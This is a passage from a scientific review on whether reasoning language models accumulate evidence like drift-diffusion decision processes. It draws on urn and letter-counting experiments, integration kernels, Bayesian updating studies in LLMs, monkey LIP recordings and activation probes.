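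*The falsifiability of actual decision-making models* (2014) replies that a model with unlimited freedom would fit everything, which is why nobody had proposed one in more than half a century. It also rejects the conclusion that existing models succeed because of their assumptions about variation. Psychologists restrict those assumptions heavily. According to *A method, framework, and tutorial for efficiently simulating models of decision-making*, the full diffusion model assumes that drift rates are normally distributed and that starting points and non-decision times are uniformly distributed. A diffusion model restricted in this way could not reproduce the coin-tossing program's two sharp peaks.

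The reply is a good defence of the models as psychologists use them on people, where researchers have tested the restricted versions for decades. Nobody has shown that a language model's drift rate follows a normal distribution across runs, and there is reason to doubt it. The language model may find a short method in one run and a long one in another, which would produce two clusters of rates. A researcher who adds the clusters to the accumulation model after seeing them is using the freedom that Jones and Dzhafarov warn about. For the fit to count as evidence, researchers should specify the form of the variation before looking at the trace lengths.

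### Misreading the parameters

Experts can also misinterpret a fit when the diffusion model is appropriate. *The Quality of Response Time Data Inference* had 17 teams analyse 14 data sets drawn from 20 students' judgements of which way dots were moving. The organisers had varied how easy the dots were to judge, whether students should favour speed or accuracy, and how often each direction occurred. For each data set, every team said whether two conditions differed in ease, caution, bias and non-decision time.

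On average, the teams got 71 per cent of these 56 judgments right, and the best team got 84 per cent right. No two teams used the same procedure. When the organisers had changed only caution, teams using diffusion models tended to report that non-decision time had changed too, while teams using the linear ballistic accumulator often reported a change in ease. These reports counted as mistakes, but some may have been correct, since people who are trying to be accurate may also concentrate harder or check which button they are about to press.

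For a reasoning model, this means that an apparent drop in non-decision time after a request for brevity could be a drop in the boundary instead. The exercise also provides little evidence about whether mimicry can be detected, because none of the data came from a system known not to accumulate evidence. Two of the teams fitted no model and used summary statistics such as average times, and they were right 70 and 77 per cent of the time.

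### Rival explanations of trace length

Some alternative explanations are specific to language models, and psychologists have had little reason to consider them. The table lists five ways a model could write longer traces on harder problems without accumulating evidence as it writes.

| Process | Why harder problems would get longer traces | What would separate it from accumulation |
|---|---|---|
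| Answer first, write afterwards | The model writes more to justify an answer that it favours only weakly | Cutting the trace short hardly ever changes the answer |
| Learned template | Training examples had longer working for problems of a kind that looks hard | Length follows the wording of the problem, even if the evidence is the same |
| Prompt length | Hard problems often take more words to state, and the model restates them | Among prompts of equal length, stronger evidence does not shorten the trace |
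| Full recount | Hard problems often contain more items | The trace covers every item, even if the early ones settle the matter |
| Repeated attempts | Hard problems need more attempts before one passes a check | Unfinished runs have the same average length still to go, however strongly they favour an answer |

An accumulator's leading answer should often change early on. In the 60/40 urn game, the colour that leads after five draws matches the player's final answer in only about 70 per cent of games. If a reasoning model's answer after a tenth of its trace matches its final answer nearly every time, even on questions it often gets wrong, the answer was probably fixed before the model began to write. The model could still have accumulated evidence while reading the prompt, but the length of its trace would not measure that accumulation. The swapped-reasoning result of Carlon and colleagues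 counts against a pure version of this early-decision explanation for the models they tested.

Vankov and colleagues' explanation of long traces is close to the learned-template explanation. To test for a template, researchers could write the same urn problem once as a casual question and once in the style of a mathematics competition. They could also keep the wording fixed and change only the balls, from 22 red and 18 blue to 30 red and 10 blue. Trace length should change with the style if the model is following a template, and with the mix of balls if it is accumulating evidence. The second comparison also tests whether prompt length explains trace length, because both prompts contain 40 balls.

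The order of the balls can show whether a model is doing a full recount. If the first eight balls are all red, a player who needs a lead of 8 can stop there, regardless of the next 32. A model that recounts will go through all 40. The letter-counting results of Xue and colleagues, described earlier, suggest recounting.

Repeated attempts are the closest counterpart to extrema detection. A model might try one approach after another and stop at the first that passes a check, without carrying anything over from the failures. If each attempt has the same chance of passing, a run that has already failed four times needs as many more attempts, on average, as a new one. For an accumulator, the remaining length depends on the current lead. In the 60/40 game, a player who leads by six reds has about 10 draws left on average, while a player with no lead has 37, however long each has already played.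 Researchers could estimate a model's current lead by cutting off a run and sampling its answer many times, then test whether runs with a strongly favoured answer tend to have less left to go.

These processes can also occur together. A model might answer first on familiar questions and make repeated attempts on unfamiliar ones, and the pooled trace lengths might then look like the output of an accumulator. Stine and colleagues would have missed the differences between their six participants if they had pooled the data. Pooling questions or models carries the same risk.

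### Networks whose mechanism is known

A method for detecting accumulation should correctly classify systems whose workings are known, and vision research has several. *The neural network RTNet exhibits the signatures of human perceptual decision-making* (Rafiei, Shekhar and Rahnev, 2024) describes an image-recognition network that accumulates evidence by design. RTNet processes the same image repeatedly, each time with a slightly different random set of connection strengths. It adds the output of each pass to a running total for each possible answer and responds when one total reaches a threshold.

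Rafiei and colleagues compared RTNet with 60 people and three other networks on noisy pictures of handwritten digits. None of the other three adds up fresh noisy samples:

- CNet passes information between its blocks of layers with a delay, so its later blocks work from incomplete input at first.
- BLNet feeds each layer's activity back into the same layer over several cycles.
- MSDNet can answer from any of its layers and stops at the first that is confident enough.

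All four networks were less accurate under a lower threshold and slower on average when the images were noisier. Three of them, including CNet and BLNet, were slower when wrong than when right, as people were. These patterns would therefore not have identified RTNet as the network that accumulates samples. The shape of the response-time distributions came closer to identifying it, because only RTNet's distributions, like people's, had a longer slow tail both for easy images and when accuracy mattered more.

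Even this difference may not come from accumulation. The other networks can produce only as many distinct response times as they have layers, blocks or cycles, so they could have failed because they had too few. RTNet was also better than the others at predicting which images would slow people down. It reached about 80 per cent of the highest score that the variation between people allowed, but BLNet reached 64 per cent without summing new samples.

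BLNet is also a less clear-cut control than it seems, because it has a running state and a stopping rule. In *Recurrent neural networks can explain flexible trading of speed and accuracy*, which introduced it, the network averages its outputs over all the cycles so far and stops when the entropy of the average falls below a threshold. But every cycle works on the same image with no new noise, so the averaging has no noise to remove. *Emergent mechanisms of evidence integration in recurrent neural networks* reports that networks trained on images with unchanging noise gained nothing from extra processing time, possibly because they had no internal noise. A language model's prompt is also fixed, and its main source of new randomness is token sampling, so accumulation of the kind in RTNet would have to work through the text the model writes.

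In *Computing a human-like reaction time metric from stable recurrent vision models*, Goetschalckx, Govindarajan and colleagues (2023) derived a response time from a network that has no stopping rule. They measured the network's uncertainty at each cycle and used the area under the resulting curve, which is larger when uncertainty stays high for longer. In one task, the network had to classify two dots as being on the same object or not. The measure increased with the distance between the dots, as do people's response times.

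Goetschalckx and colleagues describe the measure as a summary of evidence accumulation, but activity in the network started at each dot and gradually spread until it filled the object. The time depended on how far the activity had to spread. This process differs from averaging noisy samples. The network was trained only on correct answers, not on human response times, so human-like timing can arise without anyone fitting the network to it and without a diffusion process.

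The model in *Inferring response times of perceptual decisions with Poisson variational autoencoders* (2025) encodes images with a network and updates the probability of each answer by Bayes' rule, so it too accumulates evidence by design. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) found that the time its network used on an image correlated with human response times, but the correlation was only 0.15 among the 60 per cent of images that people recognised fastest. The human times also included the time taken to find the right label among ten and move a mouse to it.

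*Distributional signatures of computation* (van Valkenhoef, Schuman and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to infer a mechanism from timing. A person searched for a small face made of black and white pixels, hidden among up to 320,000 others. Three models did the same task. Two were diffusion models that kept a map of where the face might be. One of these sampled locations at random, and the other sampled wherever the face seemed most likely to be. The third model examined random patches, re-examined any that seemed promising, and moved on if a final check failed.

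Average search time rose roughly in a straight line with image size for the person and for all three models, so the models had to be distinguished by their full distributions of search times. The model that searched and checked produced the distribution closest to the person's. That model works much like the repeated attempts in the table above, though it gathers some evidence at each location. The result comes from one person's data, but it suggests that repeated attempts are a serious alternative explanation even for human behaviour.

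Van Valkenhoef and colleagues also propose inferring the mechanism from the shape of the distribution. On their account, more accumulation turns an exponential distribution into an ex-Gaussian one, the distribution of the sum of an exponential and a normal variable. But Stine and colleagues point out that an extrema detector with normally distributed non-decision times produces exactly an ex-Gaussian distribution. So although the shape can rule out some processes, it isn't enough by itself to identify accumulation.

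Researchers could build similar controls with a language model. As a positive control, they could have the model draw balls one at a time from a simulated urn, write down the lead, and stop when it reaches 8. As a negative control, they could have the model state its answer first and then write a justification of varying length, and move the answer to the end before analysis. If a method cannot tell these two controls apart, researchers should not use it to judge a model whose mechanism is unknown.

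### Model recovery

Model recovery measures how often an analysis identifies the wrong process. The researcher simulates many data sets from each candidate process, using realistic parameters and the same number of trials as the real experiment. The researcher then fits every model to every data set and counts how often the best-fitting model is the one that generated the data. The invented figures below show a possible result for 100 data sets from each of three processes.

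| Process that generated the data | Accumulation fits best | Repeated attempts fit best | Learned template fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulation | 88 | 10 | 2 |
| Repeated attempts | 35 | 60 | 5 |
| Learned template | 20 | 5 | 75 |

The analysis recognises 88 per cent of accumulators, as the top row shows, but the first column is more useful for deciding what to conclude from real data. Accumulation fits best in 143 of the 300 data sets, and only 88 of those came from an accumulator. If the three processes were equally likely to begin with, a verdict of accumulation would be right about 62 per cent of the time. The counts also give the likelihood ratios from the section on stating the claim. A verdict of accumulation is about 2.5 times as likely for data from an accumulator as for data from repeated attempts (88 to 35), and 4.4 times as likely as for data from a learned template.

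Stine and colleagues ran this kind of check on 600 simulated data sets, half generated by integration and half by extrema detection, for a task in which participants answer when ready. They compared the fits using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, and treated a difference of 10 points as strong support. With 120 trials per data set, the comparison did not strongly support either model in 181 of 200 data sets. With 1,200 trials, that number fell to 63 of 200. With 12,000 trials, the comparison strongly supported the correct model in all but one data set.

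Two hundred runs of one question are therefore far too few to distinguish even these two strategies by fit alone, though they would be enough for a rough EZ-diffusion estimate. A better design needs fewer runs. When Stine and colleagues fixed the non-decision time in advance and included very strong evidence, about 2,100 simulated trials separated the models by more than 1,000 points. At 900 tokens per run, a reasoning model would use about two million tokens to complete that many trials.

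## Controlling the evidence and measuring its weight

In the previous section, an extrema detector could pass for an accumulator because the researcher could adjust the assumed quality of the evidence until the model fitted. Researchers can't make that adjustment when they write the evidence themselves, as a list of letters or coin tosses. They then know how a perfect accumulator would answer for every list and can compare the system's answers with those. The method doesn't rely on response times, so it also works when a language model answers from a single forward pass.

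### Integration kernels

An integration kernel shows how much the evidence at each position in a sequence affects the final choice. Suppose a system reads seven letters and has to say whether A or B was more common. It counts each A as +1 and each B as −1, multiplies each value by the weight for its position, and adds the results. It answers A if the total is positive and B if it is negative. The table shows the totals for three kernels on two sequences, each containing four As and three Bs.

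| Kernel | Weights, first letter to last | AAAABBB | BBBAAAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | +4, so A | +4, so A |
| Recency | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | −8, so B | +16, so A |
| Primacy | 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | +16, so A | −8, so B |

A perfect counter has a flat kernel and gets both sequences right. A system with a recency kernel gives too much weight to late letters, and one with a primacy kernel gives too much to early ones.

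To estimate a kernel, researchers show the system many random sequences and record how strongly it favours A after each. For a language model, they can use the difference between the scores it gives to the two possible answers. They then fit the regression

y = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_Tx_T + error

Here y is the preference for A, b is any constant bias towards one answer, and T is the number of letters. Each x is +1 for an A, −1 for a B and 0 for an irrelevant letter, and the weights w₁ to w_T form the kernel. If changing the third letter from B to A typically raises y by 2 when the other letters stay the same, w₃ is 1.

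A flat kernel is good evidence of counting only if the answers are also accurate. Stine and colleagues showed that a system that answers from one randomly chosen moment also has a flat kernel. On a sequence of 22 As and 18 Bs, however, that system will be right only 55 per cent of the time. Extrema detection does no better, because all letters are equally strong evidence.

### Counting letters one turn at a time

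Xue and colleagues estimated kernels for seven fairly small language models, including versions of Qwen, Gemma and Nemotron. All used at most 12 billion parameters per token. Each turn of the conversation showed one letter, and they filled in the model's reply as "WAIT" on every turn before the last, so the model always saw the whole sequence. The standard sequence had 40 letters, 22 of one target letter and 18 of the other. Other sequences had 20 or 60 letters, a larger or smaller majority, or irrelevant letters mixed in.

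At the last letter, the researchers continued each conversation in two ways. In one, the model answered immediately, and in the other, it first wrote a reasoning trace of up to 4,096 tokens. The researchers tested each model on 200 sequences in each of seven conditions.

Direct answers were close to guesses. In five of the seven conditions, the probabilities they gave to the right letter scored worse on average than always giving 50 per cent would have. The score penalises confident mistakes heavily, so this does not mean that the models were usually wrong. The kernel had a small peak at the start, little weight in the middle and a steep rise at the end. Relying on recent letters lowers accuracy in this task. A system that judged the standard sequence by its last five letters would be right only 60 per cent of the time.

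Direct answers also got worse as sequences got longer, although the majority letter led by 6 in the 60-letter sequences and by only 2 in the 20-letter ones. An accumulator that made a small random error with each letter should have done better on the longer sequences, because the lead grows in proportion to the number of letters, while the total error grows only with the square root of that number.

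After the models wrote a trace, the kernel was almost flat. The direct answers and the answers after a trace followed the same conversation, so the difference came from what happened after the last letter, though the sampling settings also differed for some models. The flat kernel adds little to the finding that answers became more accurate. Every standard sequence had a lead of exactly 4, so a model that always named the majority letter with the same confidence would have a flat kernel however it reached its answers. The uneven kernel of the direct answers is more informative because it shows which letters the models gave too little weight.

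In the four models whose attention they could record, Xue and colleagues found that the answering step drew mostly on the first and last letters, with or without a trace. This counts against one possible explanation, that after a trace the model draws on all the letters evenly when it answers. In the traces they examined, the model went through the letters in order, wrote down counts and sometimes checked them. The answering step then drew partly on the written counts.

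Trace length depended mainly on the number of letters and hardly changed when 8 of the 39 letters in a sequence were irrelevant. This is further evidence of recounting, since a model that recounts has to go through the irrelevant letters too.

Another test examined whether practice would improve direct answers. Each model played ten 20-letter games in one conversation and was told after each game whether its answer was correct. Over the ten games, the models became more confident but gave less probability to the right answer, and the last letter gained even more weight. The feedback may have caused these changes, but so may the growing length of the conversation. By the last three games, a smaller share of the models' attention went to the letters of the current game.

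### What a kernel leaves open

Xue and colleagues warn that a kernel is "not an estimate of an internal accumulator". Suppose a letter ten turns before the end has 37 per cent of the last letter's weight. The system may have added both letters at full strength and then lost 63 per cent of the earlier one through a leak. It may instead have given the earlier letter only 37 per cent of full weight when it arrived and lost none of it afterwards. Or it may have kept no total and looked mostly at recent letters when it answered. In an accumulator, the kernel shows only the product of the weight a letter receives on arrival and the share of that weight that survives to the end.

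Varying the sequence length could help separate these possibilities. With a leak, a letter's weight depends on its distance from the end, whereas a preference for fixed positions would favour the same positions at every length. The recency effect appeared at the end of sequences of all three lengths, which counts against a preference for fixed positions. But every message stated the step number and the total number of steps, so a model could have anticipated the end and given more weight to letters near it.

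Language models make errors other than recency. In the evidence-gathering game of *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, players press one of up to four buttons each round and see red or green. One button gives red 90 per cent of the time and the others 50 per cent. After 2 to 15 rounds, the player must name the unusual button. A single number summarises each player's kernel. It is zero for perfect accumulation, positive if old evidence fades and negative if early evidence dominates.

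Players who did well had values close to zero, while several weak models had values far above or below it. Extended reasoning generally moved the value towards zero in the eight models tested with and without it. It also reduced the accuracy lost by misusing evidence by 10.9 percentage points, and the accuracy lost by pressing uninformative buttons by 3.0 points. The researchers caution that the value is hard to estimate for players who answer almost at random, so the most extreme values are less meaningful than they seem.

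### Prior knowledge against new evidence

A model often already favours an answer when it receives evidence. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) gives the example of a model that has to work out 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, after a calculator has reported 137. How far the model should trust the calculator depends on the calculator's reliability, which is difficult to specify, so Kawada and Kellis instead measured how much weight the model still gave its initial view.

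They first recorded the probability the model gave to each possible answer with no help. They then showed it one of several values, supposedly from a tool or a user, and recorded the probabilities again. Their equation for the log odds between the suggested value and the right answer is

log odds afterwards = r × log odds before + effect of the message

Under Bayes' rule, r is 1, because new evidence is simply added to what was there before. In nine models doing arithmetic, r was between 0.20 and 0.65.

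Suppose a model initially gives odds of 20 to 1 against a suggested value, and the message multiplies the odds in favour of that value by 10. A Bayesian would still give odds of 2 to 1 against it. With r at 0.4, the initial odds shrink to 3.3 to 1, and the model ends up giving odds of about 3 to 1 in favour.

An r below 1 can be consistent with good Bayesian reasoning. If a model expects other sources to share its errors, it should give less weight to a source that suggests a tempting wrong answer. The message would then have a smaller effect for values the model already considered plausible, and the measured r would fall below 1. This explanation may apply to suggestions from users, but it is less convincing for calculators, because there is no reason to expect their errors to resemble the model's. Yet r was lower for tools (0.00 to 0.44) than for users (0.30 to 0.85) in all nine models.

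With r below 1, the equation describes a leaky accumulator that loses part of its total whenever a message arrives. Kawada and Kellis tested this interpretation by sending two messages about the same problem. The second message's effect depended mainly on the model's view after the first message, and hardly at all on its original view. When both messages supported the same answer, their combined effect was smaller than the sum of their separate effects, and the shortfall was 39 to 71 per cent of the first message's effect. Later messages also counted for more than earlier ones, as expected of a leaky accumulator.

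The models departed from this pattern by largely ignoring a message when it was repeated. A simple leaky accumulator would have added the repeat like any other message. Ignoring it is sensible, because a repeated report contains no new information, but it means the models were not just adding up every message they received.

A model that can tell that a piece of evidence is bad may still fail to discount it. Kawada and Kellis gave twelve models logic puzzles together with proposed solutions that broke the rules. When asked separately to check these solutions, with room to show their working, the models rejected 73 to 100 per cent of them. When given the same solutions as suggestions while solving the puzzles, the models adopted 93 to 100 per cent of the ones they had rejected.

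When models could show their working before answering science problems, most wrote very little, but Gemma-4-31B was an exception. On problems about electrical circuits and DNA sequences, it adopted wrong suggestions 45 per cent of the time when its working was shortest and 21 per cent when it was longest. When it had to answer without working, the figure was 93 per cent. The comparison with no working is stronger evidence that working helped, because the model determined how much it wrote, and the problems with long working may have differed in other ways.

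### Belief change in decibans

Researchers can track more closely how a model adds up evidence by asking it for a probability after each piece. *BayesBench* (2026) does this with a version of a 1960s psychology experiment that closely resembles the urn game. It reports that a model's intermediate estimates can depart from Bayes' rule in ways that its final accuracy does not reveal. In a task about a coin of unknown bias, for instance, larger models could move their estimates too far towards the extremes.

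The natural unit for such changes is the deciban, ten times the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the odds change. A factor of 10 is therefore 10 decibans. In the 60/40 urn game, each red ball adds about 1.8 decibans, and the player stops at a lead of 8, which is 14.1 decibans. The running total of decibans is the cumulative weight of evidence.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) measures, in decibans, how much a model's belief in a biological hypothesis changes. A typical hypothesis is that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in a certain type of cancer cell. The model gives a probability before seeing any evidence and again after each of up to 16 results from related experiments. A further experiment, which the model never sees, shows whether the data support the hypothesis. Half of the hypotheses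 are supported.

Nobody knows exactly how many decibans each result is worth, so a model's updates can't be compared with a perfect accumulator's. Igoe and colleagues compared them with outcomes instead. If the updates are the right size, the odds of being supported should be ten times as high for hypotheses the model has just moved up by 10 decibans as for similar hypotheses it has left unchanged. The researchers summarised the comparison with a slope, which is 1 when updates are the right size and below 1 when they are too large.

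Every model overreacted. An open Qwen3 model that answered without a trace had a slope of only 0.13, so when the model moved by 10 decibans, the odds of support were only about 1.35 times as high. The best slope in the study, 0.89, came from a version of the Qwen3 model that the researchers had trained to give accurate probabilities without writing a trace. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had slopes between these two values.

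A better test of accumulation than whether the changes in decibans from one result to the next add up to the total change is whether a result has the same weight wherever it appears and whichever results accompany it. The changes add up whatever the system is doing. Igoe and colleagues took pairs of results, one supporting the hypothesis and one against it, and compared their joint effect with the sum of their separate effects. For the untrained Qwen3 model answering without a trace, the two differed by 7.5 decibans, a factor of almost six in the odds. Reinforcement learning cut the difference to less than 1 deciban.

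Some of the original gap could be justified, because two experiments on the same cell line may share a flaw, and a careful scientist would not simply add their results together. But the order of a fixed set of results should make no difference, and the models showed a primacy bias, giving more weight to earlier results. Letting them write a trace reduced this bias by about half a deciban.

Among the trained models, the one with the most accurate probabilities had the largest primacy bias, at 1 deciban, and a gap of 4.2 decibans on the paired results. A model can therefore forecast well without adding evidence consistently, and accuracy at the end of a sequence is weak evidence that it has summed the evidence in it. Letter counting and the two-message experiment showed recency instead of primacy, so a kernel measured on one task may not describe the same model on another.

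### Same answer, different weight

In the urn game, the player needs to know only the lead, because the two possible mixtures are known. When a coin's bias could be anything, the player also needs to know the number of tosses. Under a common assumption about the possible biases, somebody who has seen one head in two tosses and somebody who has seen 20 heads in 40 should both put the chance of another head at 50 per cent. If the next toss is a head, the first person should move to 60 per cent but the second only to 51 per cent, because the second has already seen many more tosses.

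Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, used this fact to measure how much evidence a model's answer is worth. They gave nine open-weight models, with between 8 billion and 397 billion parameters, either a written record of coin tosses or a summary of the number of heads and tails. They then added new tosses, usually 16, and used a regression to compare the influence of the old proportion of heads with that of the new one:

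weight = number of new tosses × (influence of old proportion ÷ influence of new proportion)

A perfect observer who has seen 64 tosses gives the old proportion four times the influence of 16 new tosses, so the weight is 16 × 4, or 64.

The models often gave 64 tosses a weight far from 64. Depending on the model and the question, they treated a record of 64 tosses as worth between 20 and 53 tosses, and a summary of 64 tosses as worth between 9 and 151. The largest models were no closer to the correct value than the smallest. Qwen3.5-397B gave the same summary a weight of 9 tosses when asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses, and 25 when asked for the chance of heads on the next toss.

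Li and colleagues also selected records and summaries that had led to almost identical estimates, and followed both with the same 16 new tosses. In four of six models, the estimate based on the summary then moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one based on the record. In a fifth, the estimate based on the record moved 2.5 times as far, and in the sixth the two moved by similar amounts. An experimenter who compared only the initial estimates would have concluded that all six models treated records and summaries as equivalent.

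Line breaks also affected the models' predictions. Three models hardly changed their predictions of the next toss when the 16 new tosses continued the line of the original record instead of starting a new one. The last letter's strong effect in the counting experiment may therefore depend partly on layout, because each letter arrived in its own message. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that presenting all the letters in a single prompt could produce a different kernel.

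Reasoning removed most of these differences. When three of the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, they wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. The 64 tosses then had the weight of 58 to 67 tosses, whether they were presented as a record or a summary. If a model miscounted, it based its answer on the wrong total.

### Building the count or reading it out

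All of these experiments measure a function from evidence to answers. They can show that the function is close to that of a perfect accumulator, or that it leaks, overreacts or depends on the form of the evidence. But different procedures can compute the same function, so the experiments don't show where the system holds the sum or how it computes it.

A model counting letters might build its count by writing the trace, which Xue and colleagues call the construction account. On the readout account, the model has already formed the count while reading, and the trace only helps it use that count. Both accounts predict poor direct answers, accurate answers after a trace, and a nearly flat kernel.

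The researchers favour construction, mainly because the traces show the model recounting. Attention cannot settle the matter, because the answering step drew heavily on the last letter, where a model that had kept a running count would probably store the total. A direct answer might therefore fail either because no total was stored there or because the model could not use the stored total. Anthropic's interpretability researchers have found a running character count inside one of the company's models, so networks of this kind can form such totals while reading.

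Li and colleagues propose that the models they tested re-estimate the weight of the evidence from the text each time they answer, rather than keeping a running total. They tested this in Llama-3.1-8B by blocking everything after a record of 64 tosses from drawing directly on the first 48. The model had already processed the last 16 tosses with the earlier ones in view, so a running total stored in those 16 would have survived. But the record kept only 34 per cent of its influence on the answer and 29 per cent of its weight. This is evidence against a complete total being stored at the end of the record, though it is one result from one small model.

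They also changed some models' activations so that the models would answer as if they had seen a record with more heads. In two 8-billion-parameter models, 16 new tosses removed most of the change, but an unrelated passage of the same length did not. This fits the proposal, since the text contained no tosses to support the altered answer. In Qwen3.8-27B, however, the change lasted about as well as a belief based on real tosses. Three-quarters of that model's layers pass along a running state instead of accessing the earlier text directly. This might explain the difference, but Qwen3.8-27B was the only model of its kind tested.

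A model can also estimate a proportion without an exact count. Qwen3-32B counted the heads in a 64-toss record correctly only 5 per cent of the time, yet its estimates followed the proportion of heads fairly well. Similarly, the best-calibrated model in Igoe and colleagues' study weighed up to 16 experimental results without writing anything. Construction may therefore explain exact counting but not rougher judgments. To test the readout account directly, researchers would have to look for a count in the activations after each letter, before the model starts writing its trace.

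## Tracking the forming decision inside the model

A system that keeps a running total of evidence should hold that total somewhere while it is still deciding. Neuroscientists have looked for such a total in monkeys' brains since the 1990s. Their dispute about what they found is relevant to language models because researchers in both areas often rely on averages.

### Ramps that could be made of jumps

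Most of the recordings come from the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a part of the monkey's parietal cortex where many cells fire before the animal looks at a particular spot. In the standard experiment, a monkey reports the direction of moving dots by looking at one of two targets. Averaged over many trials, a cell's firing rate climbs steadily before the monkey looks at that cell's spot, and it climbs faster when the motion is clearer. The diffusion model's decision variable should behave the same way.

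Latimer, Yates and colleagues argued in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making* (2015) that this climb might exist only in the average. Averaging a language model's runs could produce the same illusion. Suppose a researcher runs a two-option question five times and measures, at several points in each trace, the probability of the answer the model eventually gives. In these invented figures, each run stays at 50 per cent until some moment and then jumps to 100.

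| Share of trace written | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Run 2 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Run 3 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Run 4 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Run 5 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Average | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 |

The average rises smoothly, as it would if every run had gained 10 points at a time, but no run is ever at 70 per cent. If the jumps came later on harder questions, the average would climb more slowly, which would look like a lower drift rate.

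Latimer and colleagues fitted two models to each of 40 cells whose average activity ramped. In the ramping model, the firing rate follows a diffusion process up to a boundary. In the stepping model, the rate jumps once, up or down, at a random time. The stepping model fitted 31 of the 40 cells better. It also came closer to predicting how much the firing varied between trials. The ramping model predicted this variation less accurately than a constant would have.

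Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016) objected in *Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex…"* that if cells' firing jumped at the moment of decision, it should stay at a neutral level on slow trials until just before the response, but it doesn't. In other experiments, monkeys saw a series of shapes that each carried a known amount of evidence, and the cells' firing changed by a graded amount with each shape. Late shapes had as much effect as early ones. They should have had less if each cell's firing jumped only once, because more cells would already have jumped.

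Shadlen and colleagues also considered the comparison unfair because the stepping model could place its jump at any time, while the ramping model had to start at a fixed time. The monkey had probably used only about 70 to 300 milliseconds of evidence from trials lasting 500 to 1,000 milliseconds, and a short climb that starts at an unpredictable moment looks much like a jump. They suggested that the monkey might have been waiting for one striking burst of motion, a strategy called extrema detection.

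Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2016) replied in *Response to Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex…"* that they had claimed only that stepping was the better statistical description of most of the cells. Even this limited claim depended on the details of the ramping model. When Zoltowski et al. (2019), in *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons*, gave the ramping model a more flexible relationship between accumulated evidence and firing rate, the model accounted for about as many cells as the stepping model. For many cells, the fitted ramps were so noisy that the difference between ramping and stepping became less clear.

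### Watching single decisions

New probes that record many cells at once have since let researchers follow individual decisions. Talluri and Nienborg (2024), in *Tracking the evolution of a single choice*, compare the advance to watching a whole flock turn instead of one bird.

Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024), in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, recorded up to 203 LIP cells at a time and combined them into one signal. On individual trials, the signal wandered and spread out over time much as a diffusion process would. It also passed three tests that a decision variable should pass:

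- Its early values predicted the choice and the response time.
- Its later values predicted them better.
- Once the researchers took a later value into account, the earlier ones added much less.

The last test is particularly useful because a running total already includes its earlier values, so those values should add nothing to the latest one. They still added something, but Steinemann and colleagues expected this because they had recorded only a fraction of the relevant cells.

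Averages were also misleading in the superior colliculus, which helps to control eye movements and receives signals from LIP. Its average activity during the task looks similar to LIP's. Stine, Trautmann and colleagues (2023), in *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions*, recorded from both areas at once. On single trials, LIP activity drifted while the colliculus produced sudden bursts, which the researchers interpret as the mechanism that ends the decision. Some bursts came before the decision was over, but they did not show up in the average because their timing varied from trial to trial.

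A decision can also form gradually at first and then suddenly. In *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions*, Luo, Kim and colleagues (2025) had rats listen to clicks from the left and right and turn to the side with more clicks. At first, the clicks drove the activity of the recorded cells. Then the activity rapidly changed course and became largely insensitive to new clicks. Luo and colleagues took this change as the moment the rat committed to a choice, and estimated when it happened on each trial. Only clicks before that moment influenced the rat's choice.

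Researchers can record every activation in an open language model, so they don't have the neuroscientists' problem of recording from too few cells. But they can still mistake sudden jumps for gradual ramps if they average over questions or runs.

### Three ways to follow a decision in a language model

Researchers can force an early answer by cutting the reasoning trace short and adding text that ends it, then record the probability the model gives each option. This shows what the model would answer if it had to stop there, but not that it had already settled on that answer. It might work out an easy answer in the few forward passes after the cut. The added text can also create a preference the model did not have before.

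Researchers can also train a probe to predict the coming answer from the model's activations, without interrupting the model. A probe may miss an answer that is stored in a form it cannot detect. It may also pick up something other than a decision, such as the difficulty of the question. For example, a probe trained to predict whether the model will answer correctly could give a high probability of success from the first token on easy questions. This might look like early commitment even if the activations contained no information about which answer was coming.

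In *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, Furuya and Tanimura (2026) measured how much a model's activations change from one token to the next. In reasoning models, the changes tended to be larger in runs that ended in a correct answer, especially in mathematics and science. The measure helps predict whether an answer will be right, but not which answer the model will give, so it cannot be a decision variable.

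A probe cannot predict the answer's letter from difficulty alone, since difficulty does not distinguish B from C. But it may predict the likely answer from the activations that represent the question, without tracking the decision. Sampling the same prompt repeatedly can help to detect this. Before the model writes the first token of its trace, its activations are essentially the same in every run. If some runs end in B and others in C, the answer was not yet fixed at that point, however confident the probe was. A probe that tracks the decision should start with the same prediction in all the runs and then separate those that end in B from those that end in C.

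The layer decoding described in the section on measures of thinking time is called the logit lens, and it can misread early layers. The tuned lens addresses this by training a small translator for each layer. Patchscopes addresses it by inserting the activations into a separate prompt and having the model put their content into words. In the middle of a trace, all output-based readouts can also mislead because the model's final step predicts the next word, which may not reflect the answer it is forming. "B" may score highly just because the model is about to discuss option B, and a settled answer may score poorly because the next word is "However".

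### Early answers to easy questions

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared probes and forced answers with what a reader could learn from the trace, using DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. The models answered four-option questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests general knowledge, and GPQA Diamond, which has harder science questions. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each unfinished trace and either named the answer the text had reached or replied that there was none yet.

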